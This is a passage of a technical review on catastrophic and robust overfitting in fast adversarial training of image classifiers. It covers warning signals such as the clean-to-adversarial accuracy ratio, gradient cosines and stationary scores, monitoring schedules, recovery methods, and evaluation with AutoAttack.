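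Sources disagree more about clean accuracy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, found that it collapsed on training images just as accuracy under the training attack jumped. Both changes raise the ratio. For example, a model with 75% clean and 45% adversarial accuracy has a ratio of 0.60. If adversarial accuracy rises to 75% while clean accuracy drops to 50%, the ratio reaches 1.50. If clean accuracy instead rises, as Pan found, to say 80%, the ratio reaches 0.94.

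The experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Li and colleagues | Pan |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255 | Plain FGSM with a step of 8/255 |
| Time of collapse | Epoch 64 of 200 | Epochs 19–21 of 100 |
| Learning rate | Constant until epoch 100 | Changes throughout training |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | Frozen when measuring gradients | Recalculated before each test |

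Batch normalisation may plausibly explain the disagreement. During adversarial training, many of the statistics behind its running averages come from attacked images. If the network starts to process attacked and clean images differently, those averages may fit clean images poorly, and clean accuracy can drop even though the weights could still classify the images well. Pan recalculated the statistics on 4,096 training images before each test, which would remove such a drop. Without this step, the averaged weights scored no better than chance. Li and colleagues say they froze the statistics when measuring gradients, but not how they handled them when measuring clean accuracy.

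The drop in clean accuracy may also be temporary. In Li and colleagues' results, clean accuracy on test images was 73.13% at the most robust checkpoint and 89.93% at the end of training, when accuracy under PGD was zero. The model must therefore have recovered its clean accuracy without recovering any robustness. Low clean accuracy can also persist to the end of training, as it did in Wang and Zhang's FGSM-trained network, which had a ratio of 1.80.

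The ratio is therefore often high after a collapse, but it may not exceed 1. Someone who waits for it to pass 1 could miss three of the four collapses in Zhao and colleagues' table.

### Recognising a collapse and predicting one

Once the collapse is under way, a sudden jump in the ratio, such as from 0.60 to 0.95, stands out within one or two batches of 128 images, because the standard error at that batch size is about 0.05. Changed training settings can cause a similar jump, so confirming the collapse requires testing the model with a stronger attack.

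A slower collapse is harder to recognise. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network with one-step DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest change of class and moves the input just past that point. Accuracy under PGD-10 started to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Accuracy under the training attack also rose more gradually than with FGSM, which in a training log could look like a model steadily becoming more robust.

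The ratio probably does not help much in predicting the collapse. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch results, FGSM accuracy rose during the same stage in which PGD accuracy fell, not before it. No published study appears to track the ratio itself batch by batch.

Pan searched the epoch-by-epoch curves of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs for early signs of the collapse. Rising variance and stronger correlation between successive measurements, two common signs of an approaching sudden change, appeared beforehand in only three runs. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better a warning, since it also reached 15 points in healthy runs.

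More frequent measurements did reveal a warning. In three runs, the cosine between the training-attack and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. That is half to three-quarters of an epoch, so measuring once per epoch can easily miss it. Calculating the cosine also requires a PGD attack, which the single-step training loop does not run, so it cannot be recovered from the accuracy counts in the training log.

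### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes of the collapse and usually tested each by designing a remedy for it. Many different remedies work, at least in some settings, so a remedy's success is only weak evidence for the theory behind it. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs at a budget of 8/255, just shortening the FGSM step to 5/255 prevented the collapse.

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples are too uniform. Without a random start, FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly plus or minus ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed model, the perturbations contained more of these smaller changes than those for a healthy model.

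Kim, Lee and Lee developed this into an explanation based on distorted decision boundaries. A decision boundary is where the model's answer changes from one class to another. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the result as a model that seems to withstand the largest perturbation but fails against smaller ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results support this description, since accuracy after the collapse was lowest at about 20% of the FGSM step. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) also reports that the perturbations from a multi-step attack shrank as robustness fell.

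However, distortion probably doesn't start the collapse, and may instead be one form the collapse takes. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's FGSM run, small perturbations became more effective than large ones only after PGD accuracy had reached zero. Their DeepFool-trained network lost its robustness without developing this kind of boundary. The training attack failed there because its perturbations became too small.

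Li and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to the weights separately for each training image. The average size of these gradients was almost constant before the collapse and then rose abruptly. This growth may not show in the combined gradient for a batch, because large gradients from different images can cancel out. When they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 just before the collapse, the gradients grew more slowly and the collapse came later. Restricting weight updates to 80 directions taken from earlier training prevented the collapse, and the final model had 47.88% accuracy under PGD. That restriction limits many kinds of change besides gradient growth, so the result does not show which of them causes the collapse.

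*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 images by gradient size and trained a separate network on each group. As the attack step increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. Because the images were grouped before training, this is better evidence that large gradients cause collapse than seeing gradients grow as a network collapses. However, images with large gradients may also differ in other ways, such as being harder to classify.

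Two other studies look at how the gradient is distributed across pixels. FGSM moves every value by the same amount, even where the gradient is tiny and its sign means little. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, argue that these small entries play a key role, and leave the corresponding pixels unchanged when constructing the attack. Mehouachi and Jabari measure how concentrated the gradient g is with a participation ratio:

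$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\big(g,\ \text{sign}(g)\big) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

Here d is the number of input values. If all 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image are equally large, the participation ratio is 3,072 and the FGSM direction matches the gradient exactly. If 100 entries are equally large and the rest are almost zero, the participation ratio is about 100 and the cosine is only 0.18. Most of the FGSM perturbation then goes to input values that hardly affect the loss.

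Mehouachi and Jabari found that the participation ratio fell sharply when the collapse began. They then made the attack's steps follow the sizes of the gradient's components more closely when the gradient was concentrated. On ImageNet at a budget of 6/255, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0.08% to 19.79%. The result supports their account, although the effect of better alignment is hard to separate from that of smaller perturbations, which also help to prevent collapse.

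Pan's weight-drift account describes the same event in terms of the model's parameters. It is compatible with the explanations based on boundaries and gradients, because neither can change unless the weights do. The loss measurements show how the network can remain collapsed without an increase in training loss. They don't identify which feature of the images or the attack determines the direction of the drift.

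In the most recent explanation, Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a hidden pattern to training images so that the model associates it with a chosen class. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a similar pattern for each class, and that the network learns one pathway for the contents of the image and another for the perturbation. This would let it classify clean and FGSM images correctly while remaining vulnerable to PGD. The explanation is close to label leaking, but it concerns a pattern shared by a whole class.

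To test this, they added a training penalty for patterns shared by perturbations within a class. With a random start on CIFAR-10, the penalty prevented the collapse and raised final accuracy under PGD-10 from 0.00% to 33.99%. Fine-tuning collapsed models on clean images could also restore robustness when training resumed, though the collapse tended to return.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the backdoor comparison less well. After the collapse, perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, and they conclude that the class pattern is only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although the model's predictions on them were more alike. A weak shared pattern could explain this, but so could a network that has learned to ignore the FGSM direction.

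## Cheap checks that catch what the ratio misses

The ratio fails during a collapse because it depends on the training attack, which no longer finds the model's errors. A useful check has to use a stronger attack or the gradients.

### A multi-step attack on one small batch

Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single training batch of 128 images at the end of each epoch, and stopped training if accuracy against the attack suddenly dropped. Training images suffice for this check because a collapse destroys robustness on them too.

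The test adds little compute. In the units used earlier, where a forward pass takes 1 unit and an attack step takes 3, an epoch of 390 batches of randomly started FGSM takes 390 × 6 = 2,340 units. Running five attack steps and a final forward pass on one batch takes 16 units, which adds 0.7%. Ten steps add 1.3%.

One batch of 128 images is enough to detect a collapse to zero but not a slow decline. At 45% accuracy, the standard error is 4.4 points, so a fall of 5 points could be chance. Using the same images every time removes some of this noise.

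The attack also has to be strong enough. Pan tried a three-step attack, and accuracy under it rose, so it would have made the collapse look like progress. Ten steps take little extra compute, so there is hardly a reason to use fewer.

A test at the end of each epoch can miss short collapses. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li et al. (2020) compared two 30-epoch runs of FGSM training with random starts, testing them every ten batches over the last five epochs. Both runs collapsed, but one recovered within a few batches and looked stable in its end-of-epoch results.

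### Gradient magnitude as an alarm

Adding up gradient magnitudes takes even less compute than a PGD test. In the DEAT paper, Wang and colleagues turned the sharp rise in this sum during a collapse into an alarm. They tested it on randomly started FGSM with a step of 12/255, which is large enough to cause a collapse. The alarm tracks how fast the sum grows. With S for the sum in an epoch and t for the epoch number,

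$$R_t = \frac{S_t - S_{t-2}}{2}, \qquad \text{stop if } R_t > 1.5\,R_{t-1}$$

They compared it with the small-batch PGD test over five runs of up to 30 epochs each.

| Stopping rule | Average stopping epoch | Clean | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 on one batch | 23 | 75.86% | 40.47% | 20.2 |
| Gradient magnitude | 19.4 | 73.33% | 41.80% | 16.2 |

The gradient rule stopped earlier, which probably explains the lower clean accuracy. The rule's 1.3-point advantage under PGD-100 is not conclusive, because results with the PGD test had a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

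As written, the rule can stop a healthy run. If the sum falls by the same amount every epoch, R is negative and therefore greater than 1.5 times itself. Requiring R to be positive fixes this. A slow rise in the sum also doesn't indicate a problem, since it happened during ordinary PGD training as the model became more robust.

### Scoring a single adversarial example

Gradient magnitude is a crude measure of how well an attack has worked, because the gradient can still be large at the worst perturbation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a score without this problem, the first-order stationary condition. For an adversarial example xᵏ made from an image x⁰, with g as the gradient of the loss at xᵏ,

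$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

The score uses only the slope at xᵏ to estimate how much further the loss could rise if every pixel value moved to its best allowed position. A score of zero means that, based on the slope, no allowed change would raise the loss further, so lower scores indicate a stronger attack.

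Suppose an image has two pixel values, the budget is 8, and the gradient at the adversarial example is (3, −1). If the attack has raised both values by 8, the score is 8 × 4 − (24 − 8) = 16. The first value is where it should be, but the second has moved the wrong way. Changing the second value's perturbation from +8 to −8 would raise the estimated loss by 16 and bring the score to zero.

Wang, Ma and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-10 and sorted the results into 20 groups by score. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the score fell. They also trained models using 20-step PGD with different step sizes. The distribution of the training loss was almost the same for all the models, but the more robust ones had more scores close to zero.

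The score can miss a failed attack because, like gradient magnitude, it is close to zero wherever the gradient is tiny. It also rises during normal training, so a sudden jump is more informative than the level. In a 120-epoch run, scores were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100.

The score is most useful where PGD-10 is misleading. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports on CIFAR-100 networks trained with TRADES, using a ten-step attack. The two runs below differ only in their random seed.

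| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 10.42% |

PGD-10 ranks the less robust model first. In seven of ten runs with these settings, accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square, an attack that uses no gradients. Giving more weight to stable predictions, or using larger batches, made such large gaps less common.

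In the unstable run, the stationary score rose sharply while PGD-10 accuracy on validation images barely changed. The gap between clean and adversarial training accuracy also narrowed suddenly and in some epochs became negative, so the accuracy ratio was above 1. In this case the ratio was a better warning sign than PGD-10 accuracy. An unexplained jump in the ratio is therefore a reason to run a stronger test, even when PGD-10 accuracy looks normal.

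Calculating the score for the small PGD test batch requires one more backward pass, about 0.1% of an epoch of FGSM training.

### The shape of a Frank-Wolfe attack

Frank-Wolfe is an alternative to PGD that stays within the budget without clipping. Each step moves the perturbation part of the way towards a corner of the budget, where every pixel value has changed by +ε or −ε, with the signs set by the gradient. The final perturbation is a weighted average of these corners. It changes every value by the full ε if the gradient signs stay the same throughout, but has a smaller L2 norm if they vary, because the corners partly cancel out.

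Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure this effect in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* with a distortion ratio, which divides the length of the perturbation by its greatest possible length. Suppose that k of the d gradient signs change between the two steps of a two-step attack, and that the second corner has weight γ. Then

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{1 - 4\gamma(1-\gamma)\,\frac{k}{d}}$$

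With γ = 2/3, the distortion ratio is 0.95 if 10% of the signs change and 0.86 if 30% change. In their experiments, more than 30% of the signs changed in collapsed models, compared with as few as 10% in more robust ones.

During plain FGSM training of a CIFAR-10 network, the distortion of the two-step attack fell as PGD-10 accuracy collapsed. The two-step attack fooled the model on only 16% of images, so its success rate alone would have made the model look robust.

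Two attack steps on one batch add about 0.3% to an epoch. Plain FGSM training can avoid these extra steps because the attack already computes the gradient at the clean image, and the backward pass for the weight update can also provide the gradient at the attacked image. The script only has to count how many signs differ between the two gradients. With a random start, the attack doesn't compute the gradient at the clean image, so this requires a separate pass.

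The measure does not work with PGD because large PGD steps push the perturbation into a corner regardless of the gradient signs. Networks trained without attacks also have low distortion, so a low value early in training may only mean that the model is not robust yet.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also used distortion to control the training attack, adding two steps when distortion was low and halving the number of steps when it was high. With a threshold of 0.9, the CIFAR-10 model reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack after 16.9 minutes of training. A model trained with PGD-10 throughout reached 45.38% after 49.8 minutes.

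### The cosine between attack directions

Counting sign changes is closely related to measuring a cosine. Two sign patterns that differ in k of d places have a cosine of 1 − 2k/d, which is 0.8 when 10% of the signs differ and 0.4 when 30% do. Pan's cosine between the training-attack and PGD directions fell over a similar range in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Pan compared two complete attacks, so the values aren't directly comparable, but both cosines fall when the gradient changes direction within the budget.

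Of these checks, the cosine has the clearest evidence of giving a warning before robustness falls. It also takes the most compute, because it has to run often. Running PGD-10 on a full batch every 50 batches adds about 10% to the compute for an epoch of FGSM training. Using 32 images instead reduces this to 2.6% but makes the readings noisier. Pan smoothed the curves before reading the decline, so a single low value should not count as a warning.

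The extra attacks also use random numbers, and Pan found that adding measurements changed which runs collapsed. Saving the random number generator's state before each check and restoring it afterwards should prevent this.

Two of Pan's collapsed runs show the limits of these checks. The first produced the checkpoint mentioned earlier that looked fairly robust under PGD-10 but not under AutoAttack. Its cosine of 0.055 would have exposed the problem. In the second, validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 59.2% and the cosine was a healthy 0.85, yet test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that no known check on validation data detects this kind of failure. The clean test accuracy may have been a hint, since it was 92.6%, compared with about 80% in healthy runs.

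### What to do when a check fires

Stopping training is the simplest response to a collapse. In Wong and colleagues' runs with a step of 16/255, it raised final accuracy under PGD from 0% to 40.38%. A run with a step of 10/255 never collapsed and reached 46.06%. Stopping therefore saves a usable model but loses the benefit of further training.

**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** lets training continue. Restoring all the weights is best. When Pan restored only the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% at the healthy checkpoint. Something, such as the attack's step size, also has to change before training resumes, because the same weights, data and random numbers would lead to the same collapse.

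**Training on PGD examples for a few batches** can repair a collapsed model without returning to an earlier checkpoint. Li, Jana and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD on a random validation batch every 20 training batches. When accuracy fell by more than 10 points, they trained with PGD-10 for 20 batches, then returned to FGSM with random starts. Immediately after one such recovery, the model's accuracy was between 38.7% and 41.1% under four different attacks, so its robustness was not limited to PGD-10.

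The repair made much longer runs possible. Without it, all 25 runs with the same learning-rate schedule collapsed by epoch 70. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly started FGSM, 30 epochs | 46.14% | 12 |
| The same attack with PGD repairs, longer run | 48.43% | 28 |
| FGSM with repairs, then PGD for the last epochs | 53.09% | 41 |
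| PGD throughout | 51.74% | 166 |

A threshold of 10 points is rather low for such small samples. If each validation batch has 128 images, an unchanged model will appear to drop by that much about one time in twenty, or roughly once an epoch. A false alarm doesn't harm the model, but the 20 batches of PGD-10 training it triggers add about 23% to the epoch's compute. Using a fixed validation batch would reduce false alarms.

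**Resetting to averaged weights** takes no extra training. Pan measured PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images after each epoch. If accuracy was more than 8 points below its best value so far, Pan replaced the current weights with their running average. Pan allowed at most five resets per run and waited at least three epochs between them.

Pan chose the threshold from earlier results. In 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6 points. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 29.1%. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and the average was 50.45%. Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

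It is safer to reset too early than too late. With a threshold of 8 points, one run ended at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already contained too many collapsed weights, and the run ended at 7.94%. Lowering the threshold to 3 caused several unnecessary resets but left accuracy at about 50%.

The reset fails if the average does not stay robust. Pan's base method penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, which helps keep the average stable. In plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts in the same direction as the weights, and resetting gave only 38.34%, no better than keeping the averaged model. In a modified version of Pan's method, the average never became robust, and all three runs ended below 8% despite the resets.

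The accuracy ratio can help protect the weight average, as it did in Jia and colleagues' method. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) leaves a batch out of the average if its ratio is above a threshold. The paper's text states the opposite condition, but its formula excludes high ratios, which fits the method's purpose. This simpler rule worked about as well as Jia and colleagues' version, reaching 46.53% under AutoAttack, and took no longer than ordinary averaging. When the rule was combined with a penalty on uneven outputs, thresholds between 0.80 and 0.90 all gave between 48% and 49.3%, so the exact value was not critical.

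**Adding noise** stabilized the unstable TRADES runs. When the stationary score passed a threshold, Li, Liang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches. They also did not save checkpoints with a high score. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as the 20.09% of regular runs.

### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below is for single-step training on CIFAR-10 with 390 batches per epoch. The percentages are relative to FGSM training with a random start. The thresholds are rough starting points, except for the 8-point one, which comes from Pan's experiments.

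| When | Check | Added compute | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every batch | Gradient magnitude | Almost none | If it surges, run PGD-10 immediately |
| Every tenth batch | Clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and their ratio | 1.7% | If the ratio jumps, run PGD-10 immediately |
| Every 50 batches | Cosine on 32 images | 2.6% | If several readings are below 0.5, save the weights and test more often |
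| End of epoch | PGD-10 and the stationary score on a fixed batch of 128 | 1.4% | If accuracy drops by 15 points, return to an earlier checkpoint; if only the score jumps, run a stronger attack |
| End of epoch, if affordable | PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images | 10% | If accuracy is 8 points below its best, return to an earlier checkpoint or reset to the average |

Many training scripts already run the last check to choose the best checkpoint. The script should save the current and averaged weights after every epoch and keep checkpoints from several epochs, because the most recent one may already be close to collapse.

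### A worked example

The following invented log shows a network training with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255, with the learning rate cut at the start of epoch 22. The PGD-10 test uses the same 128 training images each time, and the cosine is averaged over the last few readings in the epoch.

| Epoch | Clean | Adversarial | Ratio | PGD-10 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 74% | 44% | 0.59 | 43% | 0.81 |
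| 22 | 78% | 50% | 0.64 | 47% | 0.79 |
| 23 | 79% | 51% | 0.65 | 47% | 0.46 |
| 24 | 82% | 66% | 0.80 | 2% | 0.03 |
| 25, restarted | 79% | 54% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.80 |
| 26 | 79% | 55% | 0.70 | 47% | 0.81 |

In epoch 22, the ratio and PGD-10 accuracy rise together after the learning-rate cut, so the improvement is probably real. In epoch 23, both look normal but the cosine has dropped, so this is when to start testing more often.

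In epoch 24, clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the ratio have all improved, yet the model now resists PGD-10 on only 3 of the 128 images. The reported ratio is an average over the epoch that includes batches from before the collapse, so it is lower than the current ratio.

The person training the model restores the weights from epoch 22, the last checkpoint with a healthy cosine, and shortens the attack step to 5/255, which prevented the collapse in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs. PGD-10 accuracy returns to its earlier level. The ratio settles at about 0.7 instead of 0.64, but only because the shorter step makes the attack weaker.

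## From the training signal to a full robustness evaluation

A training run can pass every check in the monitoring schedule and still produce a weak model, as one of Pan's did. Measuring a finished model's robustness takes further tests, each covering something the training ratio leaves out. The first needs only new images, the second needs a stronger set of attacks, and the last needs someone to study the particular defence and write an attack for it.

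### Step one: new images

Rice and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. After the first reduction, accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, while accuracy on attacked test images rose briefly to 56.8% and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. The table gives test accuracy under PGD at the most robust checkpoint and at the end of training, with the change in the ratio on the same images.

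| Dataset and budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Test ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 0.66 → 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 0.53 → 0.40 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 0.59 → 0.29 |

Clean test accuracy hardly changed on the first three datasets, so tracking it would not have revealed the problem. On ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training an existing robust model, it fell from 63.0% to 49.5%.

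In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the training attack still works and the model resists it on the training images. Rice and colleagues therefore point out that no test on the training set can detect the problem. At every network width they tried, the most robust checkpoint classified fewer attacked training images correctly than the final model did, so picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those images would have selected a less robust model.

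The remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, ran PGD-10 on them during training and kept the weights with the highest accuracy. The chosen ResNet-18 network scored 53.1% on attacked test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run, which they could identify only from the test set. They also tried penalties on large weights, mixup, and cutout, which blanks out part of each image, but none did better than early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images, which another classifier labelled, raised accuracy under attack to 59.8%.

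Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. TRADES had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under a 20-step attack. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% with the same architecture, the same attack and a well-chosen checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

Adversarial accuracy is the quantity to track on the held-out images, rather than the ratio, which can be highest in the first epoch, before the model has learned much.

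### Why robustness fades on new images

Two explanations of robust overfitting trace it to the labels. An attacked picture of a cat may look slightly like a dog, but its training label is still 100% "cat". *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) treats this mismatch as mislabelling. If the correct label for attacked pictures is only a 90% chance of "cat", labelling them all "cat" is like giving one in ten the wrong label. A large network can memorise such labels, which harms its accuracy on new images.

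They derive a lower limit on the share of wrong labels. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

q is the average probability that an unaltered training image's label is correct. L limits how quickly that probability changes between nearby images, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature within the budget. For small budgets the first term dominates, so mislabelling grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the images. The proof assumes that the probability curves upwards in every direction, which is unlikely to hold for real photographs.

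Their experiments are more convincing. They used an adversarially trained network to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained another network on the altered images without any further attack. At a budget of 16/255, that network clearly overfitted, while one trained on the original images did not. Random noise didn't cause overfitting either, even at 80/255, a level they chose to make the task about as hard.

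An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), supports this. It measured training adversarial accuracy for each image, as the share of epochs in which the model correctly classified the attacked version. The images with the lowest shares tended to look ambiguous. Removing the bottom 30% of CIFAR-10 images stopped robust overfitting under PGD training, while removing the same number at random did not. A training script that keeps a count for each image can therefore identify the images likely to cause robust overfitting, but detecting the overfitting still requires held-out data.

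The second explanation concerns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) argues that a network learns these early because they help it rule out most other classes. But wheels also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, and the loss penalises this because the label gives "car" a probability of 1. Once the training loss is low, the easiest way for the network to reduce it further is to rely less on shared features and more on those unique to one class.

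To measure sharing, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to the correct class's score, averaged this over the attacked test images in each class, and took the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. Their sharing score is the sum of the positive similarities, with a maximum of 90 for ten classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the score changed as follows.

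| Checkpoint | Accuracy under attack | Sharing score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 36.9% | 16.7 |
| Most robust | 47.8% | 25.6 |
| Final | 42.5% | 9.0 |

Sharing and robustness are correlated here, but this doesn't show which causes the other. The sharing score also dropped to 2.1 after a catastrophic collapse, which usually has a different cause, so low sharing may be a result of lost robustness. The label-noise experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the suspected cause directly.

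The explanations are compatible, and both predict that less certain labels should help. Wei and colleagues cite a result in which softening the labels with another trained network raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

### Step two: stronger and more varied attacks

Testing on held-out images accounts for the generalisation gap, but revealing the attack gap takes a stronger attack. Adding steps to PGD often does little to strengthen it. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps on four robust models, using seven fixed step sizes. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below what a better attack could reach. Large steps move quickly but overshoot, while small ones settle near the starting point.

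The loss function can also cause trouble. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, whose gradient for an image with correct class y is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The z values are the model's raw scores for the classes, and the p values are the probabilities computed from them. Suppose a three-class model gives scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 98%, and PGD can still follow the gradient. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the model's predictions stay the same for every image, but the other two probabilities become so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD cannot move.

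On one published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, an improved PGD attack using the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid depending on any one step size, loss or search method. It has four components.

| Component | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size |
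| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine wrong classes |
| Square | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the model's scores but no gradients |

The automatic step size starts at twice the budget. At set points in the run, the attack halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best perturbation found so far. The number of iterations is the only setting left to choose, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100.

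The second component replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ as the highest and third-highest scores, this is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 10, 6 and 2, the result is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −400/800, which is also −0.5, so rescaling no longer masks the gradient.

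Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models that have no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

AutoAttack needed a variety of attacks. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR. On another, FAB did not lower accuracy at all, while Square cut it from 79.28% to 20.44%. On all nine MNIST models, the gradient-free Square attack was at least as strong as every other component. Croce and Hein still describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack.

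### What AutoAttack changes in a fair comparison

Papers on training methods often use different networks, training lengths and data. Pan and Yao built the FastAT benchmark to compare methods with these held constant. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, and the CIFAR-10 results below are averages over those runs.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
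| PGD training, averaged weights | 82.36% | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 55.33% | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.61% | 56.49% | 55.77% | 49.44% |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% |

FGSM-UAP starts its single-step attack from a perturbation that works on many images, and NuAT penalizes inconsistent outputs around each image. FGSM-UAP scores 1.2 points higher than NuAT under PGD-10 but 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack. The reversal is small but larger than the variation between seeds, which was below 0.2 points for both methods in each test. It may not hold on other datasets, because on CIFAR-100 NuAT was unstable and reached only 14.41% under AutoAttack, against 25.84% for FGSM-UAP.

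ELLE, which encourages the loss to behave linearly near each image, has a much bigger discrepancy. Its AutoAttack result has a standard deviation of 25 points, and Pan and Yao attribute this kind of variation to catastrophic overfitting. The published averages and deviations are consistent with two normal runs and one collapsed run. If the two normal runs scored alike, the results for each run would be roughly as follows.

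| | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two healthy runs | 73% | 53% | 52% | 47% |
| One collapsed run | 88% | 47% | 37% | 3% |

The collapsed model would then have looked only 6 points worse than the others under PGD-10. Since PGD-10 accuracy was also used to choose which checkpoint to keep, the chosen checkpoint could have had almost no robustness.

SSAT, which varies the length of its single step to prevent a collapse, also loses 13 points between PGD-50 and AutoAttack. Its standard deviation under AutoAttack is only 1.6 points, so all three runs must have had a similar gap. Repeating a run with new seeds would have revealed the problem with ELLE but not the one with SSAT.

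### A method that mainly resisted PGD

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the training attack to weight images in the loss. Its method, GAIRAT, counts how many PGD steps the model withstands on each image and gives more weight to images on which the model fails early, on the grounds that they lie closer to a class boundary. GAIRAT appeared to make networks considerably more robust than ordinary adversarial training did.

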